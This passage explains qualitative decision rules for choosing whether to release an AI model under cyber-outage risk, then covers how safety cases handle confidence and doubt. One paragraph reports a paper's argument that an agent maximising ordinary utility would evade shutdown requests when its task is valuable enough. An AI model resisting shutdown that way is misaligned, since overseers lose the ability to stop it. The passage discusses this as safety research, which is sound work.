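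This check won't catch everything, because with ranks a pass can count against A while a failure counts for nothing. With probabilities, if a pass makes A less likely, a failure must make it more likely. Before the test begins, the analyst should therefore write down how much each possible result would count. If it is too late for that, she can give a colleague a description of the test without the result and ask how much a pass or a failure should count.

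## Choosing between options without probabilities

An up-to-date ordering still leaves the company with a decision to make. Suppose it has a new version of the model ready. It can release the model on its usual terms, release it with extra safeguards such as identity checks on customers, or withhold it. The analyst rates each result from 0 to 4, where 4 is best, and puts these utilities below her levels of plausibility:

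| | No outage | Short outage | Long outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Release | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Withhold | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column stands for what would happen after an ordinary release, so that it means the same thing for every option. The extra safeguards would prevent a short outage but only limit the damage from a long one. They also put off some customers, which lowers the value of a year without an outage from 4 to 3. Withholding the model avoids the attack but wastes the money spent on developing it.

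The long outage is at level 1 because its least plausible step is. The earlier grades would put a short outage at 3 by the same method, but suppose the operator has since installed backup lines and the analyst has lowered it to 2. The rules below rank the options in the same order either way.

### Expected utility and maximin

The usual way to make such a choice is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the analyst multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds up the products. If the three states had probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the expected utility would be 3.78 for an ordinary release, 2.98 for a release with safeguards, and 1 for withholding the model.

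These scores depend on the numbers she lacks. If a long outage after an ordinary release were worth −100 instead of 0, the ordinary release would score 2.78 and the safeguards would rank first. If she then cut the probability of a long outage from 1% to 0.1%, and raised the probability of no outage by the same amount, the ordinary release would rank first again, by about 3.72 to 3.00.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the maximin rule in 1950. It needs no probabilities. It rates each option by its worst possible result and picks the option with the highest rating. An ordinary release gets 0, while releasing with safeguards and withholding both get 1. The tie is hard to accept, because releasing with safeguards is better than withholding in two of the three states and never worse. Maximin also ignores how plausible the states are, so an ordinary release would still get 0 if a long outage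 were almost impossible.

### The pessimistic and optimistic rules

Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, describe a milder version of Wald's rule. The analyst turns each plausibility π into an implausibility, which on this scale is 4 − π. For each state, she takes the larger of its implausibility and the utility u of the result. The option's value is the smallest of these numbers:

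pessimistic value = minimum over all states of max(4 − π, u)

The states have implausibilities of 0, 2 and 3, so the calculation goes as follows:

| Option | No outage | Short outage | Long outage | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | max(0, 4) = 4 | max(2, 2) = 2 | max(3, 0) = 3 | 2 |
| Release with safeguards | max(0, 3) = 3 | max(2, 3) = 3 | max(3, 1) = 3 | 3 |
| Withhold | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(2, 1) = 2 | max(3, 1) = 3 | 1 |

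The company should therefore release the model with safeguards. An option gets a high value only if it leads to a good result in every fairly plausible state. If the analyst knew nothing and gave every state a plausibility of 4, all the implausibilities would be 0 and the rule would turn into maximin.

The optimistic rule takes the smaller of plausibility and utility in each state, and then the largest of these numbers:

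optimistic value = maximum over all states of min(π, u)

This gives 4 for an ordinary release, 3 for a release with safeguards and 1 for withholding. An option does well if at least one plausible state gives it a good result. The rule is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because an ordinary release would still get 4 however bad an outage was, as long as it was fully possible that no outage would occur.

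The pessimistic rule is less cautious than its name suggests. A long outage has an implausibility of 3, so no matter how terrible it would be, it can't bring any option's value below 3. An ordinary release ranks below the safeguards here because of the short outage.

### What the axioms prove

Savage derived expected utility from axioms about preferences between options. One of them, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two options have the same results in some of the states, a person's preference between them must not depend on what those results are.

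The pessimistic rule violates this principle. Suppose two versions of the safeguards both give 4 with no outage and 3 in a long outage. In a short outage, the first gives 3 and the second gives 2, so their pessimistic values are 3 and 2. If demand for the model then fell so that both gave 1 with no outage, both pessimistic values would be 1. The analyst would no longer prefer the better version, even though the fall in demand affected both equally.

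Dubois and Prade therefore needed other axioms, and with Sabbadin they use these for the pessimistic rule:

1. The person can rank all the options, possibly with ties.
2. At least one result is better than another.
3. Replacing some of an option's results with better ones never makes the option worse.
4. If an option beats both a second option and some guaranteed result, it still beats the second option after every result below the guaranteed one has risen to that level.
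5. If two options each beat a third, so does an option that gives the worse of their two results in every state.

Dubois and colleagues prove that anyone whose preferences obey these axioms chooses as if she used the pessimistic rule, with plausibility and the utility of each result measured on the same scale. For the optimistic rule, they replace the last two axioms with their mirror images. Under the first, an option that beats two others also beats an option that gives the better of their results in every state. Under the second, if an option and a guaranteed result both beat some alternative, the option still beats that alternative after all the option's results above the guaranteed one are lowered to that level.

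These theorems make the rules testable, because an observer can check whether somebody's choices obey the axioms, but they don't show that anyone ought to obey them. The fifth axiom is far from obvious, as a numerical example in the paper shows. One bet pays 3 with a probability of 93% and 100 otherwise, so it is worth 9.79 on average. A second bet, which pays 1,000 with a probability of 93% and 2 otherwise, is worth more, at about 930. A guaranteed payment of 10 is also worth more than the first bet. But a bet that always paid the smaller of what the second bet and the guaranteed payment would pay would be worth only 9.44. Somebody who maximised the average would prefer the first bet to this one, which violates the axiom, and most people wouldn't call that irrational.

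Dubois and colleagues recommend their rules for decisions that a person makes only once, where a long-run average means less. They compare a lottery for a trip to the seaside with one for a trip to the mountains, which the player likes less. A player who follows their rules rates the mountain lottery as highly as the seaside lottery if she doesn't expect to win, and as highly as the mountain trip itself if she does. A player who maximises expected utility rates the mountain lottery below both the seaside lottery and the mountain trip. A company that releases a new model every few months makes similar decisions repeatedly, so it has some reason to maximise expected utility instead.

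### The common scale

The pessimistic rule compares a level of implausibility with a level of utility, so it needs commensurability, the assumption that plausibility and value can be put on a common scale. Dubois and colleagues call this a strong assumption and point out that classical utility theory makes it too. It follows from the requirement in their axioms that people rank all options together, including guaranteed results and bets on events.

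The analyst can find out what she has assumed by looking at one such bet. In her table, a short outage after an ordinary release has a utility of 2. A bet that gives the company the best result if there is no outage, and the worst result if there is one of any length, also has a pessimistic value of 2, because a short outage has an implausibility of 2. By using the common scale, she has assumed that the company would be as willing to take this bet as to suffer the short outage for certain. If its managers would much rather suffer the short outage, her two scales don't match.

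A mismatch can change the decision. Suppose she keeps the states in the same order but changes their plausibilities from 4, 2 and 1 to 4, 3 and 2. The implausibilities are then 0, 1 and 2, and an ordinary release and a release with safeguards both have a value of 2. Safeguards no longer rank higher, even though she has learned nothing new about the grid.

She could instead get both kinds of level at once by asking people to compare gambles like the one above. *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2018) suggests this for experts. A company and a regulator would find it harder to share one scale, because they may agree on how plausible a long outage is but disagree about how much profit would justify the risk.

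### An improvement the rule can't see

A fourth option is for the company to release the model on its usual terms but also pay for a repair plan, with spare equipment and crews on call. The plan costs very little and helps only in a long outage, so the utilities are 4, 2 and 1. This option is never worse than an ordinary release and is better in one state, yet both options have a pessimistic value of 2 and an optimistic value of 4.

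Ben Amor and colleagues call this the "drowning effect". A minimum or maximum keeps only one number, so the short outage hides any difference in the long one. *Pareto-optimality and qualitative aggregation structures* finds a similar fault in a method for choosing between options with several criteria. The method, which Richard Bellman and Lotfi Zadeh proposed in 1970, rates each option by the criterion on which it does worst.

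The fault is serious for catastrophic risk because measures against the worst outcomes often help only in implausible states. An analyst who relied only on the pessimistic value could tell the company that the repair plan was worthless.

The analyst can break ties by using the numbers that the rule discards. For each state, she writes down both the implausibility and the utility, with the larger first. One pair is worse than another if its larger number is lower or, when those are equal, if its smaller number is lower. She then lists each option's pairs from worst to best and compares the lists place by place. The method is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way, by their first letter, then their second.

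| Option | Worst pair | Middle pair | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with safeguards | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Release with a repair plan | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Release | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Withhold | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

Both versions without safeguards have (2, 2) as their worst pair. In the middle column, the repair plan has (3, 1) and the ordinary release has (3, 0), so the repair plan ranks higher. The lexicographic method never reverses a strict preference of the pessimistic rule, so the safeguards still rank first.

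### Back to expected utility

Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, asked whether a qualitative rule could always prefer an option that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. They found that it could, but that the rules modified to do this are special kinds of expected utility.

The outage table shows how this works. Turn each utility into a loss, meaning the amount by which it falls short of 4. Then replace the levels 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, for both plausibility and loss, with 1, one tenth, one thousandth, one ten-millionth and 0. Multiply the two numbers for each state and add up the products:

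| Option | Total loss, in ten-millionths |
|---|---|
| Release with safeguards | 1.1 |
| Release with a repair plan | 10.1 |
| Release | 11 |
| Withhold | about 1,000,000 |

The order is the same as in the lexicographic table. Dividing the three plausibility weights by their sum would turn them into ordinary probabilities and the totals into expected losses. Researchers call such probabilities "big-stepped" because each is so much larger than the one below it that the lower levels together cannot outweigh a higher one. The analyst could choose even bigger steps without changing the order.

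Fargier and Sabbadin stress that the repaired rules remain qualitative, since the analyst can apply them by sorting and comparing levels without writing down a probability. This is true, but someone who uses them still chooses as if a short outage were thousands of times more probable than a long one, even though the analyst said only that it was more plausible. If the true ratio were two to one, the rules could give far too little weight to the long outage.

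Ties also arise when a company plans several decisions ahead. Ben Amor and colleagues use the example of a startup whose owner chooses repeatedly between saving and advertising. One plan guarantees a utility of at least 0.5. Another can end with a utility of 0.3, but the possibility of that is only 0.2. Both rules give each plan a value of 0.5, so the plans tie.

As Weng explains in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2012), the usual theory reduces a gamble with several stages to a single stage before comparing options. It keeps only the lowest possibility on each path, which loses some information. A second obstacle may therefore not lower a path's possibility, as with the operator's backup defences.

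Ben Amor and colleagues avoid this by comparing the full list of steps on every path. They prove that a plan then always ranks above another if it is better in one situation and no worse in the others. But the lists can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, so they also propose a faster version that compares only the most important paths. It never does worse than the original rule, but it may miss the best plan.

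### Dropping the common scale

If the analyst can't defend a common scale, she might try to do without one. Dubois, Fargier, Perny and Prade investigate this in *Qualitative decision theory*. They let her rank events by plausibility and results by preference, with nothing connecting the two rankings. They also require ordinal invariance, which means that a choice between two options may depend only on which is better in each state, not on how much better it is.

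They prove that this requirement, together with axioms close to Savage's, leads to a rule now known as likely dominance. Under this rule, a person should prefer option A to option B if A turning out better than B is more plausible than B turning out better than A. The plausibilities must follow Lewis's comparative possibility, in which an event is as plausible as its most plausible state.

In the outage table, an ordinary release is better than a release with safeguards if there is no outage, and that case has level 4. The release with safeguards is better in a short or a long outage, and the higher of those two levels is 2. Because 4 is higher than 2, the ordinary release is the choice under likely dominance.

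The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the ranking. Whether a long outage would kill a thousand people or a million, the rule still favors the ordinary release because it serves a few more customers in a normal year. Withholding the model ranks last for the same reason. The rule does count the repair plan's benefit, since the plan and the ordinary release differ only in a long outage. But it also ranks the repair plan above the safeguards, because the most plausible state in which those two differ is a year without an outage.

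Giving the rule real probabilities would not save it. Suppose the grid operator can afford one of three defences, and that the next attack is equally likely to come by email, through a supplier or from an insider. The numbers show how well each defence would work, with 3 as the best:

| Defence | Email | Supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Supplier checks | 2 | 3 | 1 |
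| Internal monitoring | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Training is better than supplier checks against email and insider attacks, so it has a two-thirds chance of being the better choice. Supplier checks have the same chance of beating monitoring, and monitoring has the same chance of beating training. Under the rule, the operator should therefore replace whichever option it buys. The same cycle can arise when three experts vote on a ranking, and here the kinds of attack take the place of the experts.

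Lewis's ordering prevents the cycle but creates new problems. If the three attacks are equally plausible, every comparison ends in a tie and the operator gets no advice. If email attacks are even slightly more plausible than the others, they alone determine every comparison. Training then ranks first and monitoring last, even if monitoring is the only defence that would stop an insider from shutting down the whole grid.

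The paper concludes that such rules are sometimes "either not very decisive or may lead to overconfident decisions". It draws a close analogy with voting theory, where combining rankings is also hard without knowing how strongly people hold their preferences. For an analyst of catastrophes, overconfidence is the worse fault, because likely dominance would usually ignore a catastrophe, which is nearly always less plausible than its absence.

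*A Unified framework for order-of-magnitude confidence relations* (2012) describes the same split across the whole field, between rules like those for voting and refinements of the possibilistic rules that amount to big-stepped expected utility.

### Giang and Shenoy's pairs

Giang and Shenoy keep a link between plausibility and value but object to building pessimism into the theory. Under the pessimistic rule, a certain worst result has the same value as a gamble in which the best and worst results are both fully possible. Suppose a long outage is certain unless the operator tries an untested defence, which may work perfectly or not at all. Both options have a value of 0 under the rule, so it gives the operator no reason to try the defence. The optimistic rule has the opposite flaw, because it gives the same gamble as high a value as a guaranteed success, even though disaster is fully possible.

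Giang and Shenoy also doubt that people can classify themselves as optimists or pessimists before making a decision. They want possibility theory to work like ordinary utility theory, in which a cautious person and a bold one use the same rule with different utilities.

Their solution describes the value of each result with a pair of numbers instead of one. The analyst asks which gamble between the best and worst results would be just as good as the result in question. She then writes down the possibility of the best result in that gamble, followed by the possibility of the worst. At least one of the two numbers must be 4, the top level on her scale. The pairs run from (0, 4), where the worst result is certain, through (4, 4), where both are fully possible, to (4, 0), where the best is certain.

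Suppose she replaces utilities of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 with (4, 0), (4, 1), (4, 4), (2, 4) and (0, 4). To evaluate an option, she lowers any number in a state's pair that is higher than the state's plausibility, and then takes the highest first number and the highest second number across the states. For an ordinary release:

| State | Plausibility | Pair for the result | Pair after lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
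| No outage | 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Short outage | 2 | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Long outage | 1 | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |

The release as a whole gets (4, 2). A release with safeguards gets (4, 1), which is better because the worst result is less possible. Withholding the model gets (2, 4) and comes last.

In the example of the untested defence, trying it gets (4, 4) and doing nothing gets (0, 4), so the operator should try it. Giang and Shenoy prove that the pessimistic and optimistic systems are both special cases of theirs. A person follows the pessimistic system if she matches every result, even the worst, with a gamble in which the best result is fully possible, which Giang and Shenoy find unreasonable.

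The objection is convincing, but the pairs solve only part of the problem. A release with the repair plan gets the same pair as an ordinary release, (4, 2), because the calculation still uses minimums and maximums. The lexicographic method handles both cases, since trying the untested defence is never worse than doing nothing.

### Spohn's version for ranks

An analyst who has ranks can use a similar method with addition. Giang and Shenoy developed it, and Spohn illustrates it with a career decision. An academic with a fairly satisfying tenured job is offered an exciting research post. The post will become permanent after five years only if she does well. Otherwise, she will have to look for another job.

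Suppose she values her present job as much as a gamble between success and failure in which neither outcome would surprise her. Then she should accept the offer if she believes she will succeed, and decline it if she believes she will fail. So far this resembles ordinary decision theory.

Her present employer then offers her a place on a promotion programme. A promotion would be better than her present job but not as good as success in the new one. She should now take the new post only if her belief that she will succeed there is firmer than her belief that she will get the promotion, higher in rank than the promotion's utility, or both. The promotion's utility is measured by how firmly she would have to believe in success for the new post to be as attractive as the promotion. If her belief that she will get the promotion has rank 3 and the promotion's utility is 2, a belief in success of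 rank 3 is enough, but one of rank 2 is not.

The same reasoning applies to the outage. With the operator's new backup lines, a short outage has a rank of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and a long one still has a rank of 5. Suppose a short outage after an ordinary release is as good as a gamble in which neither the best nor the worst result would be surprising. The worst result then has a rank of 4 through the short outage and 5 through the long one, so the ordinary release is as good as a gamble whose worst result the company disbelieves with rank 4.

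The company should therefore choose the safeguards if the smaller profit they bring is better than such a gamble. This is a clearer question for its managers than a choice between utilities of 3 and 4. But it depends on the distances between ranks, which the analyst has to justify. The repair plan also still ties with an ordinary release, a fault that Fargier and Sabbadin also find in rules based on orders of magnitude.

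### Theories without applications

Spohn thinks his method gives plausible advice in the career example, but he grants that its advice may look quite implausible in other examples. He finds it hard to say whether the method would be at fault or whether people's intuitions are shaped too much by standard decision theory.

Spohn also complains, more broadly, that all decision theories of this kind now lack a convincing justification. Many people found Savage's axioms convincing when Savage proposed them. Now there are many rival sets of axioms, each with its own measure of uncertainty and decision rule, and Spohn sees little discussion of why anyone should obey them. He thinks researchers mostly enjoy "stating lots of formal possibilities".

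The theories also lack worked applications. *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* derives the pessimistic and optimistic rules in Savage's style, but Spohn notes that it contains no example and that Giang and Shenoy discuss only a small one. He challenges the theories' defenders to translate an advanced textbook on statistical decisions or planning into their own terms.

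Game theory is the most important gap for AI risk, because criminals react to what defenders do. If a bank always checks the same accounts, thieves learn to use the others, so choosing accounts at random may be better. Game theorists can use probabilities to work out how often to check each account. Spohn doesn't see an equivalent in a theory based on ranks or possibilities.

A year after Spohn's paper, Ben Amor and colleagues published work on sequences of decisions that partly answers him by providing algorithms for a standard kind of planning problem. But its main example is still a startup with four possible states, and its decision-maker faces an uncertain environment rather than an opponent. Spohn concludes that researchers should develop these theories further instead of abandoning them, and he admits that ranking theory is in no better position than the rest. Until they do, a company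 that uses one of these rules to choose a defence is relying on a method with very little record of practical use.

### Giving catastrophe absolute priority

Some people would object to all these rules because they weigh an implausible catastrophe against ordinary profits. They would put avoiding a long outage first and use profit only to break ties. Standard expected utility rules out this view through its Archimedean property, which means that no result is infinitely better or worse than another. A large enough chance of profit can therefore always compensate for a small enough chance of disaster.

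*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that AI systems need non-Archimedean utilities. It considers an AI agent that must shut down on request, must neither prevent nor cause such requests, and must otherwise do its work well. Maximizing an ordinary utility function would lead the agent to evade the request whenever finishing its task is valuable enough. The paper therefore ranks the shutdown instruction above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it.

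They also argue that people should be able to say they can't compare two options. Someone who has to choose anyway may choose differently on different days, and an AI system that learns from her choices would model her as irrational. An analyst who forces a company's managers to compare profits with lives could likewise conclude that the managers are irrational.

Absolute priority doesn't remove the need for probabilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. If a person's preferences between gambles are complete, transitive and independent of any parts the gambles share, but not necessarily continuous, she compares the gambles by a list of expected utilities, starting with the first item and moving to the next only if there is a tie. Each item is still an average weighted by the gamble's known probabilities.

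With exact probabilities, the later items would rarely matter. If withholding the model reduced the probability of a long outage by one in a billion, the company would have to withhold it, however much profit it lost. On a scale with only five levels, options tie often, so profit can affect the choice more often.

The analyst could therefore use absolute priority as a filter. Of the four options in her table, only an ordinary release has a utility of 0 in a long outage, so she would remove it. She would then use the pessimistic rule to choose from the remaining three, which would give her the safeguards. She would still have to decide how implausible a disaster must be before she leaves it out of the filter. If she included every disaster she couldn't rule out, she might have to reject withholding as well, because there is probably some far-fetched disaster that only the new model could prevent.

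## Using the ordering in a safety case

If the company decides to release the model with safeguards, it still has to convince its board, and perhaps a regulator, that the release is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasons in a form they can check. An analyst who has ranks but no probabilities can write one, but she has to decide where the ranks belong in the argument and how to handle doubts about the argument itself.

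### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is usually a tree. The top claim is what the company wants to show, sub-claims divide it into parts that are easier to check, and evidence such as test results supports the claims at the ends of the branches. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a strict way of building such trees, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies it to cyberattacks. The top claim there is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The two sub-claims are that the model wouldn't give attackers extra help with conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

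Testers can't check a model for attacks that nobody has invented, so the sub-claim about new attacks relies on a fast response. In the study's made-up example, the company promises to detect any new kind of attack within one day, revise its safety case within another five, and take the model offline within one more. The total is seven days only if no time passes between the stages, so the company has to state this as a separate side-claim. In a further branch of the example, the company argues that seven days is fast enough because no new kind of attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection.

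A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or an inference, such as evidence that the claim is false, a fault in the evidence for it, or a gap between that evidence and the claim. One defeater for the promise of detection within a day is that attackers sometimes stay hidden for weeks or longer. The study cites the spyware Pegasus and the computer worm Stuxnet. Another defeater weakens the evidence from the shutdown drill. Even if staff took the model offline within a day in a drill, managers under pressure might keep it running in a real emergency.

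### A probability in the claim, or confidence in the argument

The same study uses a weather forecast to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If a forecaster predicts sunshine all day, and such forecasts have been right 95% of the time, the 95% describes how reliable the forecaster is, whereas the figure in a forecast of a 95% chance of sunshine describes the weather.

A company can put a probability in its claim, for instance that the chance of more than $1 billion of damage in a year is at most 1%. Or it can leave the probability out and let a reviewer judge how confident she is that the argument establishes the claim. A claim that allows for a small cyber risk may deserve much more confidence than a claim that the model poses none.

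According to the study, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put the probability in the claim where possible. The company then has to justify that probability with evidence about the particular system, which can include a quantitative risk model. Confidence in an argument, by contrast, usually comes from a general formula that doesn't depend on what the argument is about.

Ranks raise the same issue. "A long outage has a rank of at least 5" is a claim about the outage, and a reviewer may understand it and still doubt the reasoning behind it.

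### Why confidence falls towards zero

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculated confidence in the seven-day response by giving each part of the argument an illustrative probability. For each stage, the evidence has to establish the claim, and a side-claim, such as that a drill resembles a real emergency, has to be true.

| Part of the argument | Claim, given the evidence | Side-claim |
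|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% |
| Revision within five days | 90% | 90% |
| Shutdown within one day | 80% | 70% |
| No delay between the stages | | 80% |

If the seven parts are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product of their probabilities, about 17%. Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part. Here they total 150%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. This method doesn't require the parts to be independent, because the chance that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing.

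For 95% confidence in the response, each of the seven parts would need a probability of about 99.3% by either method, and a complete safety case has many more parts. If a case rested on twenty independent claims, each with a probability of 95%, the probability that all were true would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. The twenty doubts of 5% would add up to 100%, so adding them would not guarantee any probability above zero. For 95% confidence in the top claim, the company would need a probability of about 99.7% for each of the twenty.

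Few people could justify such figures for claims about how managers or criminals will behave. The study instead asked fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for estimates, giving them roles such as economist or policy analyst and letting them revise their answers over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, their estimates were better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. They estimated a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and a 67% chance that developers would have incentives not to shut a model down. Ten repetitions gave similar figures, so the method is reproducible. But fifty copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

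Multiplication also penalises careful work. If a company adds a claim to close a gap in its argument and has any doubt about that claim, the calculated confidence in the argument falls. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts adjust the result by hand, which makes it harder for others to reproduce.

The study suggests other remedies. A company could support one claim with two separate arguments. If either would be enough on its own, and each independently has an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. The company could also include a probability in the top claim, or use Bayesian networks or belief functions, which can represent claims that depend on each other.

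The most modest remedy is to use the figures only for comparisons. In the study's example, refuting the doubt about detection would raise confidence in the response from 17% to 25%, while refuting the one about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. If both would take similar effort, the company should investigate detection first, and it needs only a ranking of its doubts to decide this. Many practitioners distrust more ambitious uses. In interviews the study cites, 13 of 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

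### The strength of the weakest claim

With necessity grades, a conjunction is as strong as its weakest claim. Twenty claims with a necessity of 0.95 give a top claim with a necessity of 0.95, and so would two hundred. Ranks have the same property, which is why, in ranking theory, believing each of several claims means believing their conjunction. Whether this is an improvement over probability depends on why the claims might be false.

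Suppose there is a 5% chance that testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, and that all twenty claims are false if they failed and true otherwise. The chance that all twenty are true is then 95%. Taking the minimum gives this answer, while multiplying counts the same doubt twenty times. But if each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that all twenty are true is only about 36%, and a necessity of 0.95 for the top claim doesn't reflect the accumulated doubt.

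The analyst can keep the minimum, group the claims by their sources of doubt, and report the number of groups, which the minimum leaves out. If the twenty claims rested on four unrelated assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 81%. She should also list the company's improvements to the stronger claims, because they don't raise the minimum.

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler scale of true, false and uncertain. Assessors may call a claim true or false only if the evidence points consistently in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the methods behind it are sound. They may also assume a claim that the company can enforce or monitor. Every other claim is uncertain, and any remaining uncertainty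 makes the top claim uncertain.

Hafver and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for cracks in photographs. It does as well as human experts on test images, but the experts might find more cracks if they inspected the structure itself. That doubt alone makes it uncertain whether the tool is as good as a physical inspection. Hafver and colleagues want an assessor who gets this result to go back and improve the argument. They warn against replacing "uncertain" with a probability of 50%, which would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. They haven't yet tested the method on real cases.

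The method prevents a company from outweighing a serious doubt with strong evidence on other points. But most safety cases for frontier AI would probably be rated uncertain, with no way to tell a small gap from a large one. Another weakness of three-valued logic is that an "or" claim is uncertain whenever both its parts are. If an operator is unsure whether its staff would stop an attack, and unsure whether its automatic systems would, it must also be unsure whether one or the other would. With necessity grades, the operator can be confident that one or the other would stop the attack without being confident in either alone.

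Other researchers are trying to keep more levels without inventing numbers. *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) offers both a numerical method based on belief functions and a purely qualitative alternative. The motive, according to *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation*, is that numbers in safety cases are often a naive encoding of qualitative judgements. Converting an engineer's "fairly confident" to 0.75, for example, doesn't make the judgement more exact.

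Researchers are still developing numerical methods. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty for each claim. The top claim remains somewhat uncertain even when reviewers have full confidence in the inputs, because the links between claims are uncertain too. *Certus* (2025) describes a programming language in which analysts express confidence as fuzzy sets and write their own rules for combining them. The software checks whether those rules treat defeaters properly.

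### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby first ask whether an argument's sub-claims, if true, would guarantee the claim above them. A company that argues that its model is safe because it has dealt with five hazards must add a side-claim that there are no other hazards, and support it. Until it can, they suggest that its software mark the gap with an unsupported side-claim so that nobody forgets it.

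They then ask how well the evidence separates each claim from its opposite. In their example, engineers use a program to judge whether a system has passed its tests. The evidence that the program judges correctly is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. The requirements have since changed, so this success is no evidence that the program judges correctly under the new ones, though it looks convincing to anyone unaware of the change.

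One measure of weight, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

weight = (P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) ÷ (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

Suppose a safety case claims that criminals can't get usable help from the model. If skilled testers would have a 90% chance of failing to get such help when the claim is true and a 10% chance when it is false, their failure has a weight of 0.8 as evidence for the claim. If two testers who tried for an afternoon would have a 90% chance of failing when it is true and an 85% chance when it is false, their failure has a weight of only about 0.03.

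The wartime codebreaker I. J. Good measured the strength of evidence by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The earlier measure of a test's strength in ranks, which subtracts one grade of surprise from another, is the counterpart of Good's measure. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against calculating numbers in most cases and think judgements of low, medium and high are already a great help. An analyst can therefore follow their method using ranks instead of probabilities.

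The next step is to look for defeaters. People who build a safety case want it to succeed, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that outsiders try to break it. It mentions an external review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. Until the company deals with a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that rests on that claim count as unsupported. The company can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept a minor doubt that remains. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion.

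To accept a doubt, the company has to assess how likely it is to lead to harm and how bad the harm would be, which brings back the original problem. The study found this assessment especially hard for new kinds of attack. The company relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee these attacks, and for the same reason nobody can estimate how many the monitoring would miss.

### Deep uncertainty

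Evidence is harder to check when the system is unfamiliar or doesn't exist yet. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, distinguish four situations:

| System | Main evidence | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and engineers can test it directly | Measurements and tests | The answer itself |
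| Exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | Tests, and experience with similar systems | Part of the answer |
| Doesn't exist yet, but is of a known kind | Earlier systems, components and established theory | Whether the argument is reasonable by precedent |
| Has no precedent | Analogies, historical comparisons and contested theory | The quality of the reasoning and of the process behind any agreement |

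Barrett and colleagues put the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the last row. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that a superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe for humanity. The available evidence mostly supports theories and simplifications, such as treating AI systems trained by rewarding success as if they sought power. A reviewer has to ask whether such a simplification is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. Barrett and colleagues suspect that it would be hard to dismiss every serious objection to the book's argument.

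They recommend working out which row applies before starting the case. If one of the last two rows applies, a company should look for decisions that increase its understanding, such as a gradual release. In their trial, a fictional robotics company wanted to use an AI coding agent. The team couldn't justify deploying it, so they reduced the decision to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence.

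In the outage example, the model exists and testers can try it, so step A belongs in the second row. The same step for a model planned for next year belongs in the third. The analyst might give both steps a rank of 1, although one rank would rest on tests and the other on experience with earlier models. She should therefore record the row beside each rank. Plausibility orderings are most attractive in the last row, where probabilities are hardest to defend, but the ranks are also hardest to check there.

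### A top claim for the outage

With ranks, the company's top claim could be that every identified route to a long outage has a rank of at least 5. On the original grades, route 1 has a rank of 5 and route 2 has a rank of 6, so the claim holds. The tree beneath it might look like this:

| Sub-claim or side-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Getting usable help from the model (A) has a rank of at least 1 | Tests by skilled outsiders |
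| Stealing a copy (T) has a rank of at least 2 | A security audit and simulated thefts |
| Breaking into the network (B) has a rank of at least 1 | Records of break-ins, adjusted for the model's help |
| Failure to contain the attack (C) has a rank of at least 3 on both routes | Exercises with the operator's staff |
| The analyst may add these ranks | The wording of her questions and comparisons with reference events |
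| The search for routes was thorough | Lists by two independent teams |

A regulator can use the reference events to understand what the threshold means. A week-long storm outage had a surprise of 3, and the theft of a big software company's source code had a surprise of 2. If the two are independent, a pathway with a rank of 5 is as surprising as both happening in the same year.

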